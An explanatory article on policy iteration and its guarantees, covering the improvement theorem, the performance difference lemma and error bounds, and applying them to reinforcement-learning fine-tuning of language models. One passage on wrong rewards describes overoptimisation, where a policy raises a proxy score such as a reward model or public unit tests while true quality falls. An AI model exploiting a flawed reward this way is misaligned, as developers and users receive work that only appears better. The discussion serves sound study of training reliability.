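# When policy iteration guarantees improvement, and how approximate values and learned rewards break the guarantee

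## What would it mean for training to guarantee improvement?

Policy iteration is a method for improving a rule for making decisions. It alternates between working out how well the current rule does from every situation and changing the rule to favour the choices that came out best. The operations researcher Ronald Howard devised it to optimise the mailing of Sears catalogues. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, repeats the same two steps in some rougher form. Developers now fine-tune large language models this way, often over many rounds. Policy iteration is an attractive model for that practice because of a theorem that no round can make the rule worse when the estimates are exact. Whether anything like the theorem holds for a language model depends partly on what "worse" means, a word with several meanings in this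 literature.

### The loop, worked through on a coffee machine

A café owner has one espresso machine, which builds up limescale. Each morning the machine is in one of two states, clean or scaled, and the owner chooses between two actions, selling coffee or spending the day descaling. The reward is the day's takings: £100 for selling from a clean machine, £40 for selling from a scaled one, and nothing for descaling. Selling leaves the machine scaled the next morning, and descaling leaves it clean.

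A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, with the reward $t$ days ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later money count for less; take $\gamma = 0.9$. Three further quantities do most of the work:

- $V^\pi(s)$, the value of state $s$, is the expected return from $s$ when the owner follows $\pi$.
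- $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the owner takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards.
- $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the advantage, is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state.

Suppose the owner always sells. Policy evaluation means computing the value of each state under this policy. A scaled machine brings in £40 and is still scaled tomorrow, so $V(\text{scaled}) = 40 + 0.9\,V(\text{scaled})$, which gives £400. A clean machine is worth $100 + 0.9 \times 400 = $ £460. Descaling a scaled machine once and then going back to selling every day is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 460 = $ £414, an advantage of £14 over selling.

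Policy improvement acts on that number. The owner switches to the greedy policy, the one that takes the highest-valued action in every state: sell when the machine is clean, descale when it is scaled. A second evaluation puts the clean machine at about £526 and the scaled one at £474, up from £460 and £400. No action now has a positive advantage, so the loop stops, and for this problem the policy it stops at is the best one available. (The discount factor matters. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the same day of descaling would be worth £70 against £80 for selling, and the owner would be right never to bother.)

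### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which makes it a policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the old text with the new token added to the end. Rewards are undiscounted, and they are zero at every step until the model emits the token that ends the response, when the whole response receives a single score.

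With no discounting and one reward at the end, the return from any point in a response equals the final score. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will go on to get the answer right. A token's advantage is the change it makes to that probability. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a calculation correctly, and writing a minus sign where a plus belongs cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the minus sign has an advantage of −0.4.

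The same problem can be set up more coarsely, with the prompt as the only state, the entire response as one action, and an episode that ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, contrasts this response-level view with the token-level view, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses the response-level view throughout. The value of a prompt is then the model's average score on it, so policy evaluation can be very simple. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a separate network to predict values is resource-intensive and the result is often noisy, so developers commonly sample a group of responses to the same prompt and subtract the group's average score from each response's score. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, the correct answer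 gets an estimated advantage of +0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25.

The café owner could evaluate both states exactly, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible continuations of ten tokens, and training samples only a handful. An average of four scores is also imprecise. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, it has a standard error of 0.25. The improvement step also adjusts parameters that all states share, so raising the probability of one good token shifts probabilities in states the training data never reached.

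In preference-based training, the score at the end comes from a reward model, a network that scores responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fine-tune a language model on them to assign each text a single number, and use that number as the reward. The standard link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training picks the scores $r$ that make the recorded preferences most likely. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. A lead of one point corresponds to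 a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent.

Developers can skip the reward model when a program can check the answer. Lambert traces the name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and credits the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. The checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) is typical for mathematics. It finds the last boxed expression in the response, parses it as a number, and returns 1 if it equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a more elaborate scheme from one replication of DeepSeek-R1. That scheme gives +1 or −1 for format, plus +2 for a full match with the answer, −1.5 for a partial mismatch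 and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer. It doesn't measure whether the prose is pleasant to read. The same paper notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on rule-based reward alone, had poor language skills and mixed languages.

### How far apart two policies are

Much of the theory depends on how far a round of training moves the policy, and two measures of that distance recur. For example, a policy might answer "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each before training, and "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2 afterward.

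Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, which here is $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. It is the amount of probability that has moved, and is at most 1.

The KL divergence from one distribution $P$ to another $Q$ is $\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. With the new policy as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, this is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.193$. Swapping them gives 0.223, so the order matters. KL has no upper limit. If a policy's action probabilities change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 1 and 0, only 0.01 of probability has moved, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite because the old policy sometimes takes an action that the new one never takes.

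Qi and colleagues relate the two measures using Pinsker's inequality, by which the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence (here, 0.09 and 0.096 respectively). A cap on KL therefore also caps total variation, but the converse does not hold.

For a language model, small distances between two policies at each token can compound into a large distance over the whole response, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new policy makes every token of a 500-token response one per cent less likely, the whole response becomes less than a hundredth as likely as before.

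KL also appears in the training objective. Preference-based training commonly maximises the expected score minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from the reference policy, but it does not directly limit the size of any one step.

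### Five things that could be rising

Monotone improvement means that some quantity never falls from one policy to the next. In the literature on policy iteration and language models, that quantity may be any of these:

1. The value in every state: $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$ for all $s$, where $\pi'$ is the new policy. Exact policy iteration delivers this, and the café's two values both rose.
2. The average return, $J(\pi)$, taken over starting states or prompts.
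3. The surrogate objective, an estimate of the new policy's gain from data that the old policy gathered. In its basic form it averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visited.
4. The proxy reward, meaning the return as the reward model or grader scores it. The true reward is what the designers want.
5. The score above a fixed starting policy, $J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_0)$ after $T$ rounds.

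A few of these kinds of improvement imply others. If the value rises in every state, the average value rises too, and if the return never falls during training, it ends at least as high as it started. Otherwise, guaranteeing one kind does not guarantee another.

Average return can rise even when a model gets worse at some tasks. Suppose half of a model's prompts are mathematics and half are programming. If a round of training raises its mathematics score from 40 to 70 per cent and lowers its programming score from 90 to 80, its average return rises from 65 to 75, but the model is worse for anyone who uses it for programming. Most results about language models concern the average, so they don't rule out such losses.

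The surrogate is easier to raise than the return itself because the developer can compute it before running the new policy, but for the same reason it can rise when the return does not. In *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that standard methods update from the current batch and never check what the update did. A better surrogate on sampled responses, they argue, does not guarantee a policy better than its predecessor. They propose to optimise the gain from each policy to the next directly, and they prove that maximising the sum of these gains is the same as maximising final performance, because the gains telescope to $J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_0)$ and the starting policy is fixed. The sum therefore doesn't register drops in performance along the way. A run that scores 40, 55, 50 has the same total gain as one that scores 40, 45, 50, but only the second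 improves at every step.

Even "the policy" can be ambiguous. Large training systems generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and differences in numerical precision make the two assign different probabilities to the same text from the same parameters. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, write $\pi_k$ for the policy inside the training program after $k$ updates and $\mu_k$ for the one that generates text and serves users. They split the gain that users see into three parts:

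$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = [J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})] + [J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)] + [J(\pi_k) - J(\mu_k)]$$

A guarantee for the training program covers only the middle bracket. If the training policy improves from 60 to 62 per cent while the deployed version falls from 59 to 58, the guarantee has held even though the product has got worse.

### Three ways to go backwards

The café is small enough to show each way a round can lower the true return while the other two causes are absent.

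Value error, $\varepsilon$, is the largest gap over all states between estimated and true value. The owner has reached the best policy, under which the scaled machine is truly worth £474, but overestimates that value by £10. Selling from a scaled machine now looks worth $40 + 0.9 \times 484$, or about £475, slightly more than the £474 for descaling. The greedy step therefore goes back to selling every day, which lowers the scaled machine's true value by £74, to £400.

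Too large a change of policy can do damage even when every advantage is exact. Suppose a new assistant runs the machine and cannot tell whether it is scaled, so the only policies available are "descale with probability $p$, whatever the state". The old policy has $p = 0$ and the machine starts out scaled. Under that policy it stays scaled, and each day of descaling has an advantage of £14. The surrogate, summed over the discounted future, predicts a gain of $140p$ pounds. The true gain is $140p - 540p^2$, because the new policy also wastes days descaling a clean machine, a state absent from the old data. At $p = 0.1$ the café gains £8.60, but at $p = 0.3$ it loses £6.60. At $p = 1$ the surrogate predicts a gain of £140, but the assistant descales every day and the café sells no coffee. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be a safe guide.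 Here it ends somewhere below $p = 0.26$, since larger values lose money. A language model is in much the same position as the assistant because its parameters are shared across contexts, so an update that improves its behaviour in one context can also change its behaviour in others.

The last cause is a wrong reward. Suppose the till records £60 for a day of selling from a scaled machine because it misses the refunds to customers who send their coffee back. Using the till's figures, the owner evaluates the best policy exactly and finds that selling from a scaled machine has a positive advantage. After the owner switches to selling, the value of a scaled machine rises from £474 to £600 by the till's figures, while its true value falls from £474 to £400. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation when it continues over training. The reward from an automatic grader can also be wrong in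 places. Public unit tests are a common reward for code, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct.

More data would fix the owner's bad estimate, and a smaller $p$ would fix the assistant's overreach. Neither would fix the problem with the till, because its figures are already exact for what they measure and, when the machine is scaled, even a slight shift from descaling towards selling loses money.

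## Why can policy iteration with exact values never make a policy worse?

Howard got the idea for policy iteration from a catalogue-mailing problem at Sears, which he solved with a slower method, value iteration. This method computes the best return obtainable over one season, then over two, and so on until the answers settle. Howard (2002) recalls that the model had about 50 states and one transition each season, and that the new mailing policy was expected to bring Sears several million dollars a year. The runs were time-consuming on vacuum-tube computers, and he suspected there might be a way to go directly to the best policy. He found one after about six months of work. Howard (1960) published it in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* with artificial examples, including a toymaker's business, because the Sears work was still proprietary. The mathematician Richard Bellman had written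 about iterating on policies in 1957, but Howard says he did not know of those ideas at the time.

A two-state problem illustrates the method. State 1 has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of −0.17 and leads back to state 1. "Exit" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2, after which every reward is 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the starting policy always stays. Then $V(1) = -0.17 + 0.9\,V(1)$, which gives −1.7, and $V(2) = 0$. Exiting is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, so it has an advantage of 1.7 and the greedy policy exits. Under the new policy state 1 is worth 0. Staying for one day before leaving would be worth −0.17, so nothing beats exiting and the loop stops. (The daily penalty is small enough for modest errors in the values to hide it, which will matter once the values are estimates.)

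### The policy improvement theorem

Evaluating a policy tells you the value of taking a different action once and then following the old policy again. Policy iteration instead switches to the new action in every state at once, and on every future visit, so these one-time comparisons don't obviously justify the change.

The policy improvement theorem shows that they do. The proof here follows *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, and write $Q^\pi(s,\pi')$ for the value of acting by $\pi'$ for one step from $s$ and by $\pi$ from then on. Suppose that in every state

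$$Q^\pi(s,\pi') \ge V^\pi(s).$$

Then $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state.

Start in some state $s_0$. Let $r_0$ be the first reward and $s_1$ the next state, and spell out what the left-hand side means:

$$V^\pi(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[r_0 + \gamma V^\pi(s_1)\right].$$

The condition holds in $s_1$ too, whichever state that turns out to be, so $V^\pi(s_1)$ is at most the expected value of $r_1 + \gamma V^\pi(s_2)$ when $\pi'$ chooses the second action as well. Substitute that in:

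$$V^\pi(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^\pi(s_2)\right].$$

After $n$ substitutions, the right-hand side contains $n$ rewards earned by the new policy plus the term $\gamma^n V^\pi(s_n)$. This term goes to zero as $n$ grows, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the values are bounded, so the right-hand side approaches the new policy's full return, $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$.

Each line of the proof is the value of following the new policy for one more day before reverting to the old one. In the café, a scaled machine is worth £400 if the owner sells every day. Following the new policy for one day and then reverting is worth £414. Three days of it are worth £425, five days £435, and keeping to it for ever £474. An extra day never lowers the figure. (On days when the machine is clean it doesn't raise it either, because both policies sell.)

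The greedy policy always satisfies the condition. $V^\pi(s)$ is an average of the Q-values in state $s$, weighted by the old policy's probabilities, and the highest of a set of numbers can't be below their average.

### Where the loop stops

If the new policy's one-step value is strictly higher in some state, the first inequality in the proof is strict there. The later inequalities never lower the bound, so the value of that state strictly rises.

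The other possibility is that no action in any state has a positive advantage. Then, for any other policy $\rho$, $Q^\pi(s,\rho) \le V^\pi(s)$ in every state, and the same substitutions with the inequality reversed give $V^\rho(s) \le V^\pi(s)$. So $\pi$ is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Since a policy that no single change of action improves is already optimal, policy iteration can't get stuck the way many optimisation methods can, at a point that no small change improves although a far better one exists elsewhere.

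A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Each round of policy iteration before the last raises at least one value and lowers none, so no policy can repeat and the loop must end. The number of policies limits the number of rounds, but this limit can be too large to be useful in practice. A problem with 50 states and two actions has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{15}$.

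The lecture notes *Policy Iteration* give much better limits. They show that the new policy's value in each state is at least the old policy's highest Q-value there. Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap between the current and best possible values by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap at least halves every seven rounds.

That bounds the gap but not the number of rounds needed to close it. The notes bound the number of rounds with a 2016 proof by Bruno Scherrer, which is simpler than Yinyu Ye's original 2011 proof. If $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma) < 1$, every $k$ rounds permanently rule out at least one inferior action in some state, until none is left. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the smallest such $k$ is 22. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are at most 50 inferior actions, so the loop reaches an optimal policy within 1,100 rounds. In practice, it tends to need far fewer.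 In a car-rental example from Sutton and Barto's *Dynamic Programming*, with up to 20 cars at each of two sites and therefore 441 states, policy iteration reaches the optimal policy in four improvements.

If two actions are equally good, the greedy step may alternate between them forever, and a program that waits for the policy to stop changing will never halt. To prevent this, *Policy Iteration* recommends a fixed order of preference among tied actions. Exact values are an idealisation even here, so checking whether the values have stopped changing can also fail, because a computer's rounding can give two equally good policies slightly different values.

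### How much a change of policy gains

The theorem establishes that the return doesn't fall, but it doesn't show how much the return rises. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for the difference in return between any two policies.

The derivation needs one trick. Run the new policy from $s_0$, and at each step add and subtract the old policy's value of the current state. The discounted sum of $\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ telescopes, leaving only $-V^\pi(s_0)$. So

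$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big)\right].$$

Given the state and the action, the expected value of the inner bracket is the old policy's advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. The gain is therefore the expected discounted sum of these advantages along the new policy's path.

To write this as an average, let $d^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ be the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Then

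$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

This holds in the two-state example. The new policy is in state 1 only on the first day, which is a share of 0.1. Exiting there has an advantage of 1.7. State 2 makes up the other 0.9 and contributes nothing, so the average advantage is 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17. Dividing by 0.1 gives 1.7, which equals the rise in value from −1.7 to 0.

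The lemma also gives a second proof of the theorem. If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, then so is any weighted average over states. The weights matter when the new policy is better in some states and worse in others. They come from the new policy, so a developer who has only run the old one doesn't know them.

In the café example, descaling has an advantage of £14 when the machine is scaled and −£46 when it is clean. The old policy always sells, so a machine that starts scaled stays scaled under that policy.

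| New policy | Share of time scaled | Share of time clean | Gain predicted from the old policy's states | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descale only when scaled | 53% | 47% | £140 | £74 |
| Descale every day | 10% | 90% | £140 | −£400 |

The two changes have the same average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, since both new policies descale a scaled machine. But the second policy spends nine-tenths of its discounted time making a £46 mistake that could not be detected from the old data. The average misses this mistake, even though every advantage in it is exact, because it weights states by how often the old policy visits them instead of how often the new one does.

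*Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) points out that using the correct weights means estimating a separate distribution over states for every candidate policy, and there may be a great many candidates. This is possible in principle but takes a lot of work, so the usual compromise is to use the old policy's weights and keep the new policy within a trust region around the old one.

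The weights cause a further difficulty, which Kakade and Langford call a measure mismatch. A small step improves the return in proportion to the advantages in states that the current policy visits, but the shortfall from the best policy depends on the advantages in states that the *best* policy visits. A policy can therefore seem to have little room for improvement on its own data, even when large gains remain in states it rarely visits. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a chain of 50 states that has a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left. Random choices take about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then a learner that relies on its own experience has nothing to learn from. Exact policy iteration needs only one greedy step to make the policy move right in every state, because each state is worth more than its neighbour to the left, even if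 the difference is minute.

By the lemma, the gain for a language model trained without discounting equals the expected sum of the old model's token advantages along responses that the *new* model writes. If an update makes the model start proofs in an unfamiliar style, the gain depends on how well it chooses tokens in the middle of such proofs, but the old model's responses may include few or no proofs in that style. Treating the whole response as a single action removes the mismatch in states, because the prompt is then the only state and training doesn't change which prompts arrive. The average is still over responses that the new model writes, so the mismatch is now in the actions.

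### Gradual updates with exact advantages

The greedy step replaces one action with another outright, whereas neural-network training moves probabilities by degrees. The closest exact counterpart is the soft update, which multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its advantage:

$$\pi'(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,e^{\eta A^\pi(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $\eta > 0$ is a step size, and $Z(s)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) writes the rule with $Q$ instead of $A$. This gives the same policy, because $Q$ and $A$ differ by $V^\pi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state and cancels in the rescaling.

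To apply the improvement theorem, it is enough to check that the new policy's average advantage is never negative in any state. The old policy's own average advantage is always exactly zero, since advantages measure departures from its average. Subtracting that zero, divided by $Z(s)$, gives

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)A^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)\left(e^{\eta A^\pi(s,a)} - 1\right).$$

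Each nonzero advantage has the same sign as the bracket it multiplies, so no term in the sum is negative. The condition therefore holds, and the value of every state rises or stays the same. This argument works for any step size $\eta$. When $\eta$ is very large, the soft update is practically the greedy step, which also cannot lower any state's value.

The café assistant's large step lost money only because the policy had to use the same probability in both states. When each state has its own probabilities, even the largest step can't make the policy worse.

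The soft update also gives the policy that maximizes, in each state, the average advantage minus a KL penalty, $\tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)$. Leaving the policy unchanged would give zero, so the new policy's average advantage must be at least as large as its penalty, which grows as the new policy moves further from $\pi$.

In the two-state example, suppose the old policy exits with probability 1 per cent. State 1 is then worth about −1.54. One soft update with $\eta = 1$ raises the probability of exiting to 4.6 per cent and the value to −1.15, and another raises them to 14 per cent and −0.65. With further updates, the value keeps rising towards 0 but never reaches it. If the old policy never exited, the update would change nothing, because it multiplies the old probability by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero. Unlike greedy policy iteration, the soft update can't introduce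 an action that the old policy never took. A language model gives almost every token some probability, but the soft update has nearly the same problem with an action whose probability is one in a billion.

Researchers usually study the rule as the natural policy gradient applied to softmax policies, which store a number for each action in each state and turn those numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the rule is equivalent to a 2009 algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues designed for a different purpose. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) describes the natural policy gradient as underlying TRPO and PPO, two mainstream reinforcement learning algorithms.

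Ordinary gradient ascent on the same stored numbers also never makes the policy worse, provided the gradients are exact. It differs from the soft update mainly in multiplying each advantage in the exponent by the action's current probability, so a rare action's probability changes slowly even if the action is excellent. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) expresses the improvement in each state as a sum of products whose two factors always share a sign, much as in the proof above. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that with small enough steps, and starting states that cover the whole problem, the policy's values approach the best possible ones in the limit. However, the improvements can be so small that convergence takes extremely long, as the title of the 2021 paper indicates. The soft update can converge much faster. *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint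 of Actor-Critic Algorithms* shows that it shrinks the gap to the best possible values geometrically, as policy iteration does, if the step size grows fast enough from round to round.

### What the proof assumes

The argument relies on three conditions, each at an identifiable point:

- Exact values in every state. The substitutions apply the condition at $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, wherever the new policy leads. A misjudged action in one reachable state is enough to break the chain, even if the old policy hardly ever went there.
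- A free choice of action in each state. The greedy policy must be one that the learner can actually adopt. No change open to the café assistant satisfies the theorem's condition in both states. Small changes still help, but the theorem no longer identifies them.
- The right reward. The proof uses $r$ only as the number that the evaluation added up. If a reward model supplies that number, the guarantee covers only the reward model's score, just as it would cover only the till's figures in the café. The number must also keep its meaning between rounds. If developers retrain the reward model after each round, the old and new values measure different things, and the theorem can't compare them.

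## How much can a policy lose when its values are only roughly right?

In the café, a £10 error in one estimate cost the owner £74, because the owner acted on it every day from then on. A greedy step can magnify an error only up to a limit, and the proof of that limit uses the same substitutions as the proof of the policy improvement theorem.

### The cost of one greedy step

Suppose the estimates $\hat V$ of the current policy's values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, and let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy that follows from them. Write $r(s,\pi)$ for the expected reward in $s$ under $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over the next state $s'$. Then

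$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,\pi') &= r(s,\pi') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V^\pi(s')] \\
&\ge r(s,\pi') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat V(s')] - \gamma\varepsilon \\
&\ge r(s,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat V(s')] - \gamma\varepsilon \\
&\ge r(s,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V^\pi(s')] - 2\gamma\varepsilon = V^\pi(s) - 2\gamma\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces true values with estimates, and the fourth replaces estimates with true values. Each replacement introduces an error of at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The third line holds because $\pi'$ is greedy, so no other policy scores higher on the estimates.

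With exact values, the improvement theorem needed $Q^\pi(s,\pi') \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state. Now the condition can fail by $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The first substitution in the proof therefore adds $2\gamma\varepsilon$ to the right-hand side, the second adds $\gamma$ times as much, and so on. The total is $2\gamma\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, which gives

$$V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{in every state.}$$

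Kakade and Langford take this bound from *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. For each method they review, they ask whether any measure of performance is guaranteed to improve at every step. They find none for greedy updates on approximate values, only this bound on the loss. The bound is 18 times the error at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 198 times the error at $\gamma = 0.99$.

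In the two-state problem from the previous section, the loss can come close to the bound. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of −0.17 a day, exiting gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose the policy is already "exit", so that both states are truly worth 0, but the estimates are +0.1 for state 1 and −0.1 for state 2. Staying then scores $-0.17 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.08$, and exiting scores $0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.09$. The greedy policy therefore stays, and the true value of state 1 drops from 0 to −1.7, a loss just under the bound of 1.8. If the reward for staying were −0.18 instead, the two actions would tie, and a greedy step that chose to stay would lose exactly 1.8.

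The loss is largest when the estimates are too high for the states the new policy leads to and too low for the states the old policy would have reached, so the maximum loss depends on the spread between the highest and lowest error. An owner who overestimated every state by the same £1,000 would lose nothing. In the café only one estimate was wrong, so the spread was £10 instead of £20, and the most the owner could lose was £90 instead of £180, compared with an actual loss of £74.

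If the same errors recur at the next evaluation, the two-state policy recovers. State 1 is now worth −1.7 but is estimated at −1.6, so staying scores −1.61 and exiting scores −0.09, and the policy switches back to exiting. The next round repeats the original mistake, and the policy keeps alternating between the best option and the worst however long training continues.

### Errors over many rounds

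Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also bounded how far the policies can end up from the best one. Let $g_k$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the best possible value and the value under policy $k$. With exact values each round multiplies this gap by at most $\gamma$. With errors, as Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, derive as a special case of a more general result, each round can also add as much as the one-step loss:

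$$g_{k+1} \le \gamma g_k + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side stops growing when the gap reaches

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 18, ten times the one-step figure.

This limits where a long run ends up, but allows any number of bad steps on the way. Every policy in the two-state problem is well within the limit, including the one that alternates between 0 and −1.7, because none can do worse than −1.7. The limit can easily be too loose to exclude anything for language models as well. Without discounting, the one-step argument allows a loss of $2\varepsilon$ per token. If every estimate of the chance of a correct answer is within one percentage point of the truth, the permitted loss for a 500-token response is about 10, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

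No proof can tighten the long-run bound, because Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis constructed a problem in which the loss approaches it. Its states form a chain numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 gives no reward, and the policy never leaves it. In every other state the policy can move one place down the chain without penalty, which is always the right choice, or stay put and incur a penalty. With the numbers above, the penalties for staying in states 2, 3 and 4 are 0.18, 0.342 and about 0.488, and they level off at 1.8 further along the chain.

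The first greedy step is the two-state example at the tie. Errors of −0.1 in state 1 and +0.1 in state 2 lead the policy to stay in state 2, where it loses 1.8. In the next round the errors move up one state, to −0.1 in state 2 and +0.1 in state 3. The policy now corrects state 2 but stays in state 3, which is 3.42 below its best value. State 3 had already lost 1.62 in the first round, because the route down from it ended in state 2, so it lost only another 1.8 in the second. After the third round state 4 is 4.88 below its best value, and after 22 rounds the latest state where the policy wrongly stays is 16.2 below. No state loses more than 1.8 in a single round, but the losses build up because each new mistake starts from a value that the previous mistake had lowered.

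The guarantee is much stronger if the loop settles on one policy. That policy is greedy for its own estimates, so by the argument above no action can have a true advantage of more than $2\gamma\varepsilon$. By the performance difference lemma, the gap to the best policy is the discounted sum of such advantages along the best policy's path, which is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 1.8. Bertsekas (2010) proves the same bound differently in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* and considers it an important benefit of methods that are sure to converge.

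### Cycling through several policies

Scherrer and Lesner found a way to get most of that improvement without waiting for the loop to converge. Their method keeps the last $m$ policies and runs them in rotation, taking the first action from the newest policy, the second from the one before it, and so on to the oldest, then starting again. Policy evaluation estimates the value of the whole rotation, and the greedy step adds a new policy to the front and drops the oldest.

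In the two-state problem, a rotation that takes its first action from "stay" and its second from "exit" loses 0.17 instead of 1.7, because it switches policies and leaves after one mistake instead of repeating it every day.

The long-run bound becomes $2\gamma\varepsilon/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)\big)$. With the running numbers, it falls from 18 with one policy to 9.5 with two and 2.8 with ten, and approaches 1.8 as $m$ grows. Scherrer and Lesner suggest setting $m$ to about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten here. They conjectured that their bounds could not be improved. In *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, Lesner and Scherrer (2013) constructed a problem showing that a guarantee of this kind is tight for a broad family of algorithms.

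But the method doesn't restore monotone improvement. If it keeps every policy since the start of training, the return can fall from one round to the next even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. With a fixed $m$, exact values guarantee only that the new rotation is at least as good as the old one started from its last policy. Starting there may be worse than running the old rotation in its proper order. Storing ten policies also takes a lot of memory when each is a large neural network.

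### Average errors and coverage

All of these bounds depend on the largest error in any state, which developers seldom know. Munos (2003) points out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that most methods for fitting values minimise an average of squared errors, which can be small even when the error in a rare state is huge. Szepesvari and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call good accuracy over the whole state space both unrealistic and unnecessary. Munos (2003) instead bounded the loss using average errors, which requires some assumption about which states the average covers.

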